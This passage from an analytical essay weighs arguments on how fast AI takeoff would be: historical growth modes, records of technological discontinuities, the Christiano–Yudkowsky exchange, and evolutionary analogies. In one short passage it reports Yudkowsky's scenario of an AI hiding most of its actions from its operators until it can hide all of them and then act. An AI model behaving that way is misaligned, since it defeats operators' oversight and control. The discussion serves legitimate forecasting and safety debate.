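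Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in the 2008 debate. He thought it absurd to forecast a one-month doubling time without first asking whether the next big innovation would be a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. Hanson replied that his estimate covered whatever innovation might come next, and that he was unsure which innovations would bring which growth rates. His figures are therefore weaker evidence about AI in particular than about the next transition in general, and they deserve less weight if there is good reason to think that AI differs from farming and industry in some relevant way.

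### Human origins in both comparisons

The arrival of humans is Yudkowsky's main evidence for an abrupt takeoff, and it is also one of Hanson's three transitions. Yudkowsky looks at how much more a human can do than a chimpanzee, while Hanson looks at how quickly the whole population and its output grew. By Hanson's measure, growth among early humans was slow. Their output took over 200,000 years to double, and after about two million years there were still only about four million of them.

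Hanson used this in 2008 to argue against Yudkowsky's view that the deepest changes, such as the arrival of human minds, speed up growth the most. He said the arrival of humans should then have raised the growth rate far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases were similar in size.

However, the figure for humans is the least reliable of the three. It compares the doubling time of the largest animal brains with that of the human economy, and Hanson himself says the two aren't directly comparable. Without that figure, he has two speed-ups, both from the last ten thousand years or so, and neither is evidence about human origins.

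The overlap may have continued well after humans appeared. In the discussion of his paper *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel suggests that human evolution may have been the main source of growth for most of the foraging era. If so, the first growth mode in Hanson's table partly reflects biological change, and the table's only purely economic cases are farming and industry.

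### The dispute over the ancient data

Two or three cases can't support much statistical confidence. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that even the fact that growth sped up all three times isn't statistically significant. If growth were equally likely to speed up or slow down at each transition, there would be a one in eight chance of it speeding up all three times.

The data behind the cases are also poor. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, judged De Long's estimates plausible but did not analyse them in depth. Garfinkel examined the ancient figures more closely, though mainly to test the hyperbolic growth hypothesis rather than Hanson's argument. The economist Michael Kremer proposed this hypothesis in 1993. It holds that from the beginnings of agriculture until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, because more people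 have more ideas. On this view, the Industrial Revolution was the steep end of one long curve rather than a break in the trend.

Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth tends to rise with population. Kremer's population figures for the years between 10,000 BC and 400 BC seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel found no statistically significant sign of the tendency until about 1750 when he left out a single data point from the start of farming. He doubts that this result means much, given the quality of the data. He leans towards the view that growth changed in character around the Industrial Revolution, partly because most prominent economic historians think so and partly because the change began in Britain rather than in China, which was about as advanced and had perhaps thirty times as many people.

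This is closer to Hanson's picture than to Kremer's, and Garfinkel calls the series of growth modes the neatest alternative to a single curve. But he thinks growth before industry was more likely too messy for any simple formula to describe. He says that someone who trusted the episodic account would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent.

In comments on Garfinkel's work, Christiano agreed that the ancient data are bad and showed how much a small error could matter. Suppose that population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a much more plausible rise of about a hundredfold, and the evidence of a speed-up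 largely disappears.

Hanson's earliest figure, ten thousand people in 2 million BC, has a further problem because it rests on genetic evidence. Another commenter explained that genetic studies measure "effective" population size, which reflects the diversity of people's ancestors and can fall while the actual population rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another.

However, errors of this kind change his doubling times fairly little. If there were 100,000 people in 2 million BC, the population doubled about five times before farming instead of between eight and nine. The doubling time would then be about 375,000 years instead of 230,000, and growth under farming would still be hundreds of times faster than under foraging. Bad data are a much bigger problem for the claim that growth was steady within each era, which is what makes an era a mode in Hanson's sense.

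### One curve or several

Christiano drew a different lesson from the poor data. He prefers a single, noisy curve of accelerating growth because a model with three separate modes needs more parameters and fits the better records since 1500 badly. He suspects people take the separate modes seriously mainly because history books describe two revolutions.

Roodman built a careful version of the single curve. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to a power B, with random shocks at every moment. Growth is steady if B is zero and accelerates if B is positive. Using data back to 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, give or take about 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date, and the median date in Roodman's model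 is 2047. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, though he does not believe that output will become infinite.

Taking these dates literally has a bad precedent. In 1960, three researchers fitted a similar curve to population and projected that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Roodman's curve, like Hanson's preferred model, implies faster growth than the world has had. Without the random shocks, a curve with Roodman's value of B that reaches infinity in 2047 has output growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, nearly double the actual rate.

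Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for the shortfall. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Once families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth in income per person in the leading economies has been steady for about 150 years. If machines could replace workers, extra output could again be turned into extra workers, and the old feedback might resume. Holden Karnofsky relied on this feedback loop in a series of essays about AI. He later called the historical record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with it in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

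Roodman objects that Hanson's model has no such mechanism. Taken literally, the model implies that farming and industry were already growing two million years ago but were too small to see until recently. Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size before it can start, but his equations don't include this. Roodman concedes, however, that growth may have come in episodes. His own model gave only about a 10 per cent chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

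By Christiano's test, Roodman's curve implies a slow takeoff, while Hanson's next growth mode would probably bring a fast one. On Roodman's curve, starting from a doubling time of 20 years, the next doublings would take about 14, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.4 years before output first doubled within a year. If output in Hanson's next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks, and the transition were as gradual in his formula as the one to industry, output would rise by less than half in the four years before it first doubled within a single year.

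Christiano accepts that a fast-growing automated sector could take over the economy in roughly the way Hanson describes, but he imagines it doubling every year or two instead of every few weeks. When it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and about ten a year or two later. He thinks this would probably still be a slow takeoff.

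## The case for the record of engineered technologies

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" bases its case for a gradual takeoff on the way people develop new technologies. The case doesn't depend on Hanson's growth modes, or on the brain emulations that Hanson expected to start the next mode. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, as Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

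### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody usually builds it earlier, and that it tends to have almost as large an effect. If both claims hold for AI, then before anyone builds a system that could transform the world in a year, someone will have built one that could do it in several years, and the transformation will already have begun. Christiano thinks this argument has a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

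He expects the weaker version early mainly because it would be profitable. Suppose a company could raise 10 billion dollars to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, a rival could almost certainly have raised 5 billion to train one that only transformed the world, and made enormous profits for those six months. Similarly, a state could have spent less to gain a smaller military advantage sooner, and used it before anyone gained a decisive one.

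Developers can also trade some qualities of a system for others. If general intelligence is extremely useful, Christiano expects them to accept a slow and expensive system to get it early. His answer to Yudkowsky's idea of a last gear is that developers would add it as soon as they could, while the rest of the system was still poor, so the first general systems would be weak.

He answers several other arguments for an abrupt takeoff in the same way. Today's AI takes a long time to put to work and very powerful AI might take very little, but the systems in between would take an intermediate time. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it. Economic growth already has this kind of feedback loop, so he doubts that self-improving AI would change the shape of the curve. He considers the gap between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for an abrupt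 takeoff, but a weak one, because evolution was barely selecting for usefulness.

Yudkowsky complained that the essay treated smooth progress as the default without examining any particular technology that had progressed smoothly. Researchers at AI Impacts had already begun to collect such cases.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for technologies that seemed to have improved abruptly, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separates cotton from its seeds. The researchers also offered a bounty for suggestions from the public. For each case they chose a measure they could track over time, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and estimated how fast it had been improving.

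AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the machine came 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a plain departure from it.

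AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. These jumps came from 63 events, only ten of which produced a jump that was both large and robust. The table lists the ten events with AI Impacts' estimates.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
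| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
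| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A copper-based ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

The researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary technology jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump, and AI Impacts treats that share, 32 per cent, as a rough upper bound. But the researchers followed some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps. The size of a jump also depends on the curve they extended. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years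 ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the earlier ships better.

Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She expects further work to add or remove no more than three of the ten events.

Large, robust jumps look rarer when measured by year than by share of progress. The average trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in any given year, but these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the average trend. The second figure is probably the better guide to a takeoff, which would pack an enormous amount of progress into a short time.

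Measuring jumps in years also makes them easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, so almost any large pyramid would have been centuries ahead of the trend. If an AI ability doubled every year, a hundred-year jump would require it to increase by a factor of 2^100, which is more than 10^30. A sudden eightfold rise would be only three years ahead, so AI Impacts would not have counted it, although it would badly surprise anyone who relied on the trend.

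Neither of the study's two AI trends contained a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, apart from a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of earlier winners, but the contest had existed for only two years. The results rule out a leap like that of nuclear weapons, but not the smaller ones that could matter in a takeoff. The AI researcher Richard Ngo also argues that machine learning differs from most other technologies in ways that make their record a poorer guide.

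### What made the jumps possible

Most of the jumps were in one feature of a product, such as the length of a bridge or the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends measured roughly what a product was for, and they had only two jumps in total. Christiano would expect this pattern, since developers work hardest on what a product is for and leave fewer easy gains there. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer where people put in more effort.

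Some of the largest jumps brought little immediate benefit. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few wanted to go, and it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons are a less clear exception than they seem. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, and the first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power. Yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion, though it calls the evidence weak.

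The transatlantic flight is different because it shows how steady progress can produce an abrupt result. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liners of 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Planes improved in speed and range, and in 1919 a modified bomber crossed the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at around four times the liners' record speed. Planes had been faster than ships for years, but they could not compete on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop.

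Grace gives a similar explanation for the ballistic missile of 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross an ocean. The first one to cross was therefore bound to be far faster than any plane. Forecasters could have predicted the jump from rocket speeds, but not from transatlantic speed records alone.

### Precursors with little impact

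In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky relies on thresholds like these. He accepts that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but denies that it usually has nearly the same effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor in Chicago could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none was an aeroplane that flew 80 per cent slower. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a digital currency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

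Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's argument can fail at several points between a system's design and its effect on the world. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the final ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, added little to existing AI techniques, yet he says it broke the trend in Go. Greater ability can also change what a system has reason to do. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would have a motive to wait until it could hide all of them, and then to act.

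The argument is also weak on timing. It establishes that weaker systems come earlier, but Christiano's view requires them to come years earlier, with time to spread through the economy. A reactor that is almost ready only an hour before the finished one would not leave time for that.

Regulation could stop weaker AI systems from spreading even if they arrived before stronger ones. Yudkowsky points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay comes from getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed vaccines in an hour would therefore change little. This is partly why he expects ordinary growth to continue until an AI can get around such obstacles.

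Christiano's argument also assumes that investors know which path leads to powerful AI. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often come from areas where few people invest. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with the transport industry, and no rival was close behind them on the same path. An AI company might likewise spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million.

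Christiano replied that he was claiming earlier systems would be able to do practically the same things as the final technology, not that they would contain 90 per cent of it. He argued that if a system could improve itself far beyond human ability in a day, there would have been one years earlier that could do so in a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to take off.

He attributed the jump in Go to increased effort. Individual programmers had written some of the best earlier programs, so easy gains remained when a large laboratory took up the problem. Even so, he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects developers to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI becomes dangerous, and doubts that anyone could surprise an industry of that size. He dismissed Bitcoin as small even compared with the AI industry of 2021.

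He also described how he thinks AI will overtake human researchers. Suppose researchers improve AI at a steady 1 unit a year, while AI systems contribute 0.1 units in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The combined rate goes from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. AI passes the researchers in the fifth year, after progress has been speeding up for some time. Once AI makes the field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the field's progress this way, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be.

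Christiano allowed for exceptions. He thought a very abrupt takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. He said his view would also move closer to Yudkowsky's if total investment jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky's examples show that a technology can cross a threshold with little warning, but he chose them because they did, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. AI Impacts at least tried to count such cases. Christiano's reply is strongest if danger comes from general usefulness, which many companies compete to improve in small steps. It is weaker if danger comes from one ability that, like flying the Atlantic, has no value until it passes a certain level, because investors would have little reason to pay for the intermediate stages.

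### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use the record of past technologies to reach a much calmer forecast than Christiano's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal even though both transformed society. They object that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The phrase fits the comparison with human evolution, which begins with one species overtaking the others.

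Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful applications, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own pace. An AI's exam score measures progress in methods, which may be very fast, but is weak evidence of what the AI will do for a hospital or a law firm. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail the technology by decades, because institutions and regulators change slowly. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

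The history of electricity shows why adoption can take so long. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work. A company that gives its staff an AI system may similarly gain little until it reorganises its work.

Christiano also expects AI to change the world gradually, but he means something far faster. Suppose AI doubled world output over thirty years, on top of ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year. Growth would rise to about 5.4 per cent a year, and output would double about every 13 years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would not be a takeoff by Christiano's test. He expects output to double in four years and later in one, and he imagines Google and its peers growing to 10 to 20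 per cent of the American economy.

Christiano infers from the record of engineered technologies that abilities improve in small steps. He thinks that AI, unlike electricity, will do more and more of the research that improves it, and he expects adoption to get faster as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from him because they infer from the same record that organisations absorb new abilities slowly, however quickly those abilities arrive. Yudkowsky agrees that institutions are slow but draws the opposite conclusion, that society will have changed very little when a dangerous system appears. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. Regulators may hold back medicine and housing, but he doubts that every country would refuse to build more factories, robots, solar panels and computers.

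### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their argument had grown after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this new interest strange, and asked how good people's evidence could have been if an update to one product changed their minds. They also say that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

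In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens objected that the argument moves from AI's effects arriving gradually to AI being continuous with past technologies, and from there to AI being normal. The effects may well be gradual at first, but it doesn't follow that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity. Commenters noted that Scott Alexander had made many of the same points a year earlier in "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology".

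The objection is right that a slow start doesn't limit how large a change will eventually be. Farming spread over thousands of years, and on Hanson's figures it still made the economy grow hundreds of times faster than foraging had. However, much of Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice depends only on the pace. They want governments to make society more resilient and to help AI spread, and both are easier with decades to do them. oliviahelens thinks their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason, that AI is abnormal, which makes it more important that Western countries don't slow their defences while their adversaries speed up.

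Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also defend the comparison with technology. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they complain that writers about superhuman AI treat it less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell admires the phrase "normal technology" but expects people to misread it, since Narayanan and Kapoor mean only that AI is normal compared with other technological revolutions.

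*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more serious problem with the word "normal". The post tentatively takes Narayanan's comments to mean that AI will progress gradually, over the next few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of their work. When machines replaced muscle power in the Industrial Revolution, people could turn to work that needed their brains. If machines replace brain power as well, it isn't clear what people would turn to. If this reading of Narayanan is right, past technologies may be a good guide to how long the change will take but a poor guide to what the economy will look like afterwards.

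## Whether evolution was selecting for intelligence at all

Christiano accepts that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees in a short time, but he doesn't think this tells us much about AI. A chimpanzee's success depends on finding food, avoiding predators and managing rivals, and hardly any of this calls for inventing machines or doing science. So for most of its history, natural selection did little to favour the abilities that later made humans powerful. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so if the human jump came from a change in what selection favoured, AI may have no such jump.

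Christiano (2018) set out this reasoning in *Takeoff speeds*, and Richard Ngo later named it the changing selection pressures argument. Christiano accepts the facts about hominids and disputes only what follows from them.

### How a jump can come out of a smooth process

Selection acts mainly on individuals, so a change can be very good for a group and still fail to spread. Suppose an ape carries a gene variant that makes it teach its tricks to the other 29 members of its band. Each of them raises 1 per cent more offspring as a result, while the teacher raises 1 per cent fewer because teaching takes time. The band raises more offspring overall, but the variant becomes rarer because most of those who benefit don't carry it. It could spread if the ape taught only its three children. Each child has an even chance of carrying the variant, so on average the variant gains 1.5 per cent through the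 children and loses 1 per cent through the teacher.

One objection is that selection always favours fitness, and humans have turned out to be extraordinarily fit. Christiano replies that human intelligence is very good for large groups of humans, but that the individuals who first had a little more of it gained much less. He adds that selection can't favour a skill for the benefit it will bring to an animal's distant descendants.

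The traits that selection favours can also change quickly. A good memory for faces, for example, helps an animal that lives in a band of fifty far more than a solitary one. The table shows an invented lineage in which technical ability becomes advantageous only after stage 4.

| Stage | Fitness | Ability to build technology | The same ability, if selection had favoured it from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
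| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 102 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 2 | 104 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 106 | 1.3 | 27 |
| 4 | 108 | 1.4 | 81 |
| 5 | 110 | 4.2 | 243 |
| 6 | 112 | 12.6 | 729 |
| 7 | 114 | 37.8 | 2,187 |

Fitness rises steadily, by 2 at every stage. Technical ability at first rises by only 0.1 a stage, as a side effect of changes that helped in other ways. Extending that trend gives about 1.7 at stage 7, but the lineage reaches 37.8. In the last column, ability triples at every stage, so extending its early trend gives the right value at stage 7.

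Christiano thinks hominids resemble the middle columns. The skills that helped apes survive overlapped a little with the skills that build technology, or humans would never have evolved. But the overlap was small enough that some simple changes to chimpanzees might have made them much better at science or at learning from one another. He also says humans beat chimpanzees by a much smaller margin at the things chimpanzees evolved to do.

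Biology has other cases of abrupt change after a shift in selection pressures. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo mentions invasive species, which can multiply rapidly in a new place, and runaway sexual selection, in which a trait such as a peacock's tail grows because mates prefer it. He thinks both are better described as a change of objective than as a species rapidly becoming fitter in the same environment. He also lists the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, as possible cases in which evolution had missed an important leap.

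### What Christiano infers about AI

Christiano finds the same contrast in engineering, where features that nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly. He expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly steadily because developers will be trying to improve it. He allows that a skill may suddenly begin to matter within a single training run, as it can in evolution. But he doesn't think this happens to machine learning as a whole, because researchers keep comparing systems by what they can do.

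He also puts a limit on how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose that, before considering hominids, someone gives a 20 per cent chance, or odds of one to four, that intelligence improves in jumps however one selects for it. Suppose also that sudden human success was certain if intelligence improves in jumps. If it improves smoothly, human success could still have looked sudden because selection changed its target. If that had a 50 per cent chance of happening, sudden success was at least half as likely with smooth improvement as with jumps. Observing it can then at most double the odds to one to two, which raises the 20 per cent to 33 per cent.

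The limit is much looser if the change of target was improbable. If it had a 10 per cent chance, the odds could rise as much as tenfold, which would take the 20 per cent to 71 per cent. In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often don't deserve a high prior probability. Christiano's story is at least specific and relies on known features of selection, so 10 per cent seems too low. But any particular figure is hard to defend with only one lineage as evidence.

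### Ngo's two questions

Ngo divides the argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture, which he considers 50 per cent likely. He focuses on culture because intellectual work depends heavily on absorbing and extending what other people know. The second is whether humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs, which he considers 30 per cent likely. He says both questions are very hard to make precise.

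Christiano's argument, as Ngo presents it, needs a yes to both questions. If the answers are independent, there is a 15 per cent chance of that, and a 35 per cent chance that simple, powerful changes existed in the animal case but developers will overlook similar ones in AI. The second combination is the most favourable to an abrupt takeoff, because large gains would be available until someone noticed them. Ngo doesn't multiply the figures, and writing the post moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. The developer question also sets a demanding standard, since developers could miss a few good ideas and still make fairly smooth progress.

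Ngo's answer about animals depends on why chimpanzees have so little culture. He thinks they have good general abilities, such as memory, and good social abilities, such as reading emotions, but lack language, teaching and skilled imitation. He gives a 45 per cent chance that the main reason is that selection didn't directly favour cultural skills in animals like them. Language, for example, needs a listener as well as a speaker, and speakers may lie or get nothing in return. This explanation fits Christiano's view best. Ngo finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

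However, many kinds of altruism face the same obstacles and evolved anyway, probably by starting among relatives. Chimpanzees are altruistic in some ways, so if early forms of culture were even more useful than altruism, it is odd that they didn't spread by the same route.

Ngo gives 40 per cent to the possibility that advanced cultural skills aren't much use until an animal's other abilities approach the human level, perhaps because skills copied unreliably are lost before anyone can improve them. He gives the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that such skills are too complex for animals with lesser abilities to acquire. For example, human infants' great skill at learning language may have required a long history of selection for general cognition.

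Both possibilities weaken Christiano's argument. If cultural skills are useful only once other abilities are in place, an animal breeder who selected for technological ability from the start would still see little progress for a long time and then a rapid rise. AI developers could see the same pattern even if they consistently aimed at usefulness.

### Whether developers would notice a simple change

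Ngo doubts that people are much better than evolution at spotting the change that matters. He suspects that someone who had never seen a cultural species would not have predicted that chimpanzees could gain enormously from learning from one another. AI developers have human intelligence to copy, but have made little progress in understanding how it works.

The field also has a poor record of recognizing important ideas. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks, and the field went on to dismiss neural networks, which now dominate it. Developers also understand the details of their networks less well than other engineers understand their products, because gradient descent sets the weights. Ngo thinks this makes them more likely to miss an important general idea.

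How much a missing idea holds back an AI system depends on how the idea combines with computing power. If the idea is worth ten units of computing, developers who find it when they have 20 units make their system 50 per cent more powerful, but those who find it at 1,000 units add only 1 per cent. Growth in computing would then smooth out the effect of late discoveries. But if computing beyond ten units is useless without the idea, and ability rises in proportion to computing with it, developers who find the idea at 20 units double their system's ability, and those who find it at 1,000 multiply it by a hundred.

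Ngo guesses that AI has moved from the first pattern towards the second, as researchers have stopped writing their own knowledge into programs and started looking for methods that make good use of more computing. He is very uncertain about this.

There is also reason to expect smooth progress even if developers overlook important ideas, because an AI can be valuable while it lacks some abilities. People can do the parts of a job that it can't, whereas an animal must do everything it needs to survive. An AI that drafts contracts but misjudges clients is still worth paying for, but a chimpanzee that could design a spear and not make one would gain nothing from the design. This supports Christiano's prediction about economic value. It supports his prediction about danger less clearly, since AI that needs people for part of every task may be useful for years before an AI that can work without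 them suddenly becomes dangerous.

### Wide ability from a small change

Yudkowsky accepts that chimpanzees did not evolve to be useful, but he thinks Christiano draws the wrong lesson from this. Building a nuclear power plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which any animal's ancestors had to master. Natural selection favored hominids who were good at chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also learn to build nuclear plants.

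Natural selection adds few genes at a time, and in hominids it started from the genes of chimpanzee-like animals. If hominids gained so many abilities from modest additions to those genes, then a brain design not very different from a chimpanzee's must be able to learn far more than a chimpanzee can. Yudkowsky describes this as a fact about the space of possible designs, so it would be true whether or not selection favoured intelligence.

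This reply is strong against anyone who thinks the human case tells us nothing about AI. It is a much weaker argument for a discontinuous takeoff, because progress towards a threshold can be gradual. Yudkowsky thinks it wasn't in the human case. He says evolution didn't go through creatures that were 95 per cent as general as humans and had a tenth of their effect on the world, and he attributes this to how "the underlying cognitive technology worked" rather than to what evolution was optimising for. But we know only the route that evolution took, and Christiano claims that a search aimed at usefulness would have taken a different one.

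Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He expects generality to grow at least somewhat differently when developers aim for it, and he grants that some other technology could follow a more gradual path. It seems to him that gradient descent already goes a little way in that direction. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could handle a wide range of problems in text. He thought it lacked a chimpanzee's depth but had gained unusual breadth by learning shallow patterns from a great deal of data.

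Yudkowsky complains that Christiano doesn't explain how the new path would go. In his 2013 work on brain size, Yudkowsky tried to work out what evolution had invested and what it had got in return. He wants Christiano to say how those curves would change if engineers did the investing. Christiano instead says that circumstances were different and goes back to expecting smooth progress, which Yudkowsky calls an argument from ignorance. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky doesn't work out the new curves here either, and his own estimates rely on the hominid record that Christiano's argument calls into question.

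Christiano makes one specific prediction, that general intelligence will first appear in a weak form. Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that generality will first appear in a system less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, but he denies that progress must then be slow. Evolution could not suddenly give an early human a brain a hundred times larger, but developers could put a hundred times more computing into a promising system, perhaps within months. The system might also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing computer code or mastering Go after a day of playing against itself.

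### Small steps and cliffs

Another objection starts from how evolution searches. Tristan M (*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, 2018) compares evolution and gradient descent to walking over a landscape where each point is a possible design and higher points are worse designs, so improvement means going downhill. Both methods use information only about the ground nearby, and they take small steps. Offspring, for example, can differ only so much from their parents. If a search like this produces a sudden improvement, it must have reached a very steep slope or a cliff.

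The human jump would then be evidence that the landscape of intelligence has cliffs, even if evolution was selecting for something else. Tristan M adds that a direct search for intelligence should encounter more of them, because it always follows the steepest descent. Developers who understood the landscape well enough to take large steps could make even more abrupt progress.

He admits that selection for fitness can reach a sudden jump in intelligence that direct selection for intelligence would miss, because the direct search might get stuck at a local optimum first. Nobody knows enough about the fitness landscape to say how common this is, so he counts human evolution as only small evidence for a discontinuity and thinks any further evidence must come from knowledge of intelligence itself.

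A commenter on the post replied that there may have been no sudden jump in intelligence. On Christiano's account, evolution did not consistently select for intelligence until quite recently, and the increase after that may have been perfectly smooth. On a plot of the whole history of animals, it would still look like a jump. If a generation lasts 25 years, the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees contain about 280,000 generations, so tiny steps could have added up to a very large change. Gradual change also fits the fossils better, since hominid brains grew over millions of years. The commenter concluded that we can learn little about AI from evolution either way.

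A smooth slope still matters for takeoff speed if it is steep. In the invented lineage above, technical ability triples at each stage once selection favours it, and it rises just as steeply in the column where selection favours it from the start. If hominids show that intelligence improves quickly when selection favours it, AI could improve quickly too, though observers would see it coming.

### Training on a proxy

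Tristan M also doubts that AI developers aim at intelligence. They have mostly used narrow measures, such as skill at a particular game, and he doesn't expect them to find a true measure of intelligence until they have much better theories of it. If they train on a proxy, the ability they care about could stay low for a long time and then rise sharply, much as technical ability does in the table.

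Ngo calls a version of this problem capabilities misspecification. Developers may know what they want but fail to specify it to the training process, because good feedback is expensive or the right training environments are hard to build. They might instead train a system on the most easily measured tasks that seem to require intelligence, and hope that the skills carry over. His example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next piece of text and which turned out to be able to do many other things.

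Christiano can answer that although training fits a network's weights to a proxy, developers then judge the finished system by what it can do and choose their next method accordingly. Natural selection had no such second stage. If developers test their systems every few months, an ability that arises by accident can grow for only that long before someone notices it. This is a good answer if developers test for the right abilities and a single round of training adds only a modest amount of ability. That developers want useful systems doesn't guarantee either condition.

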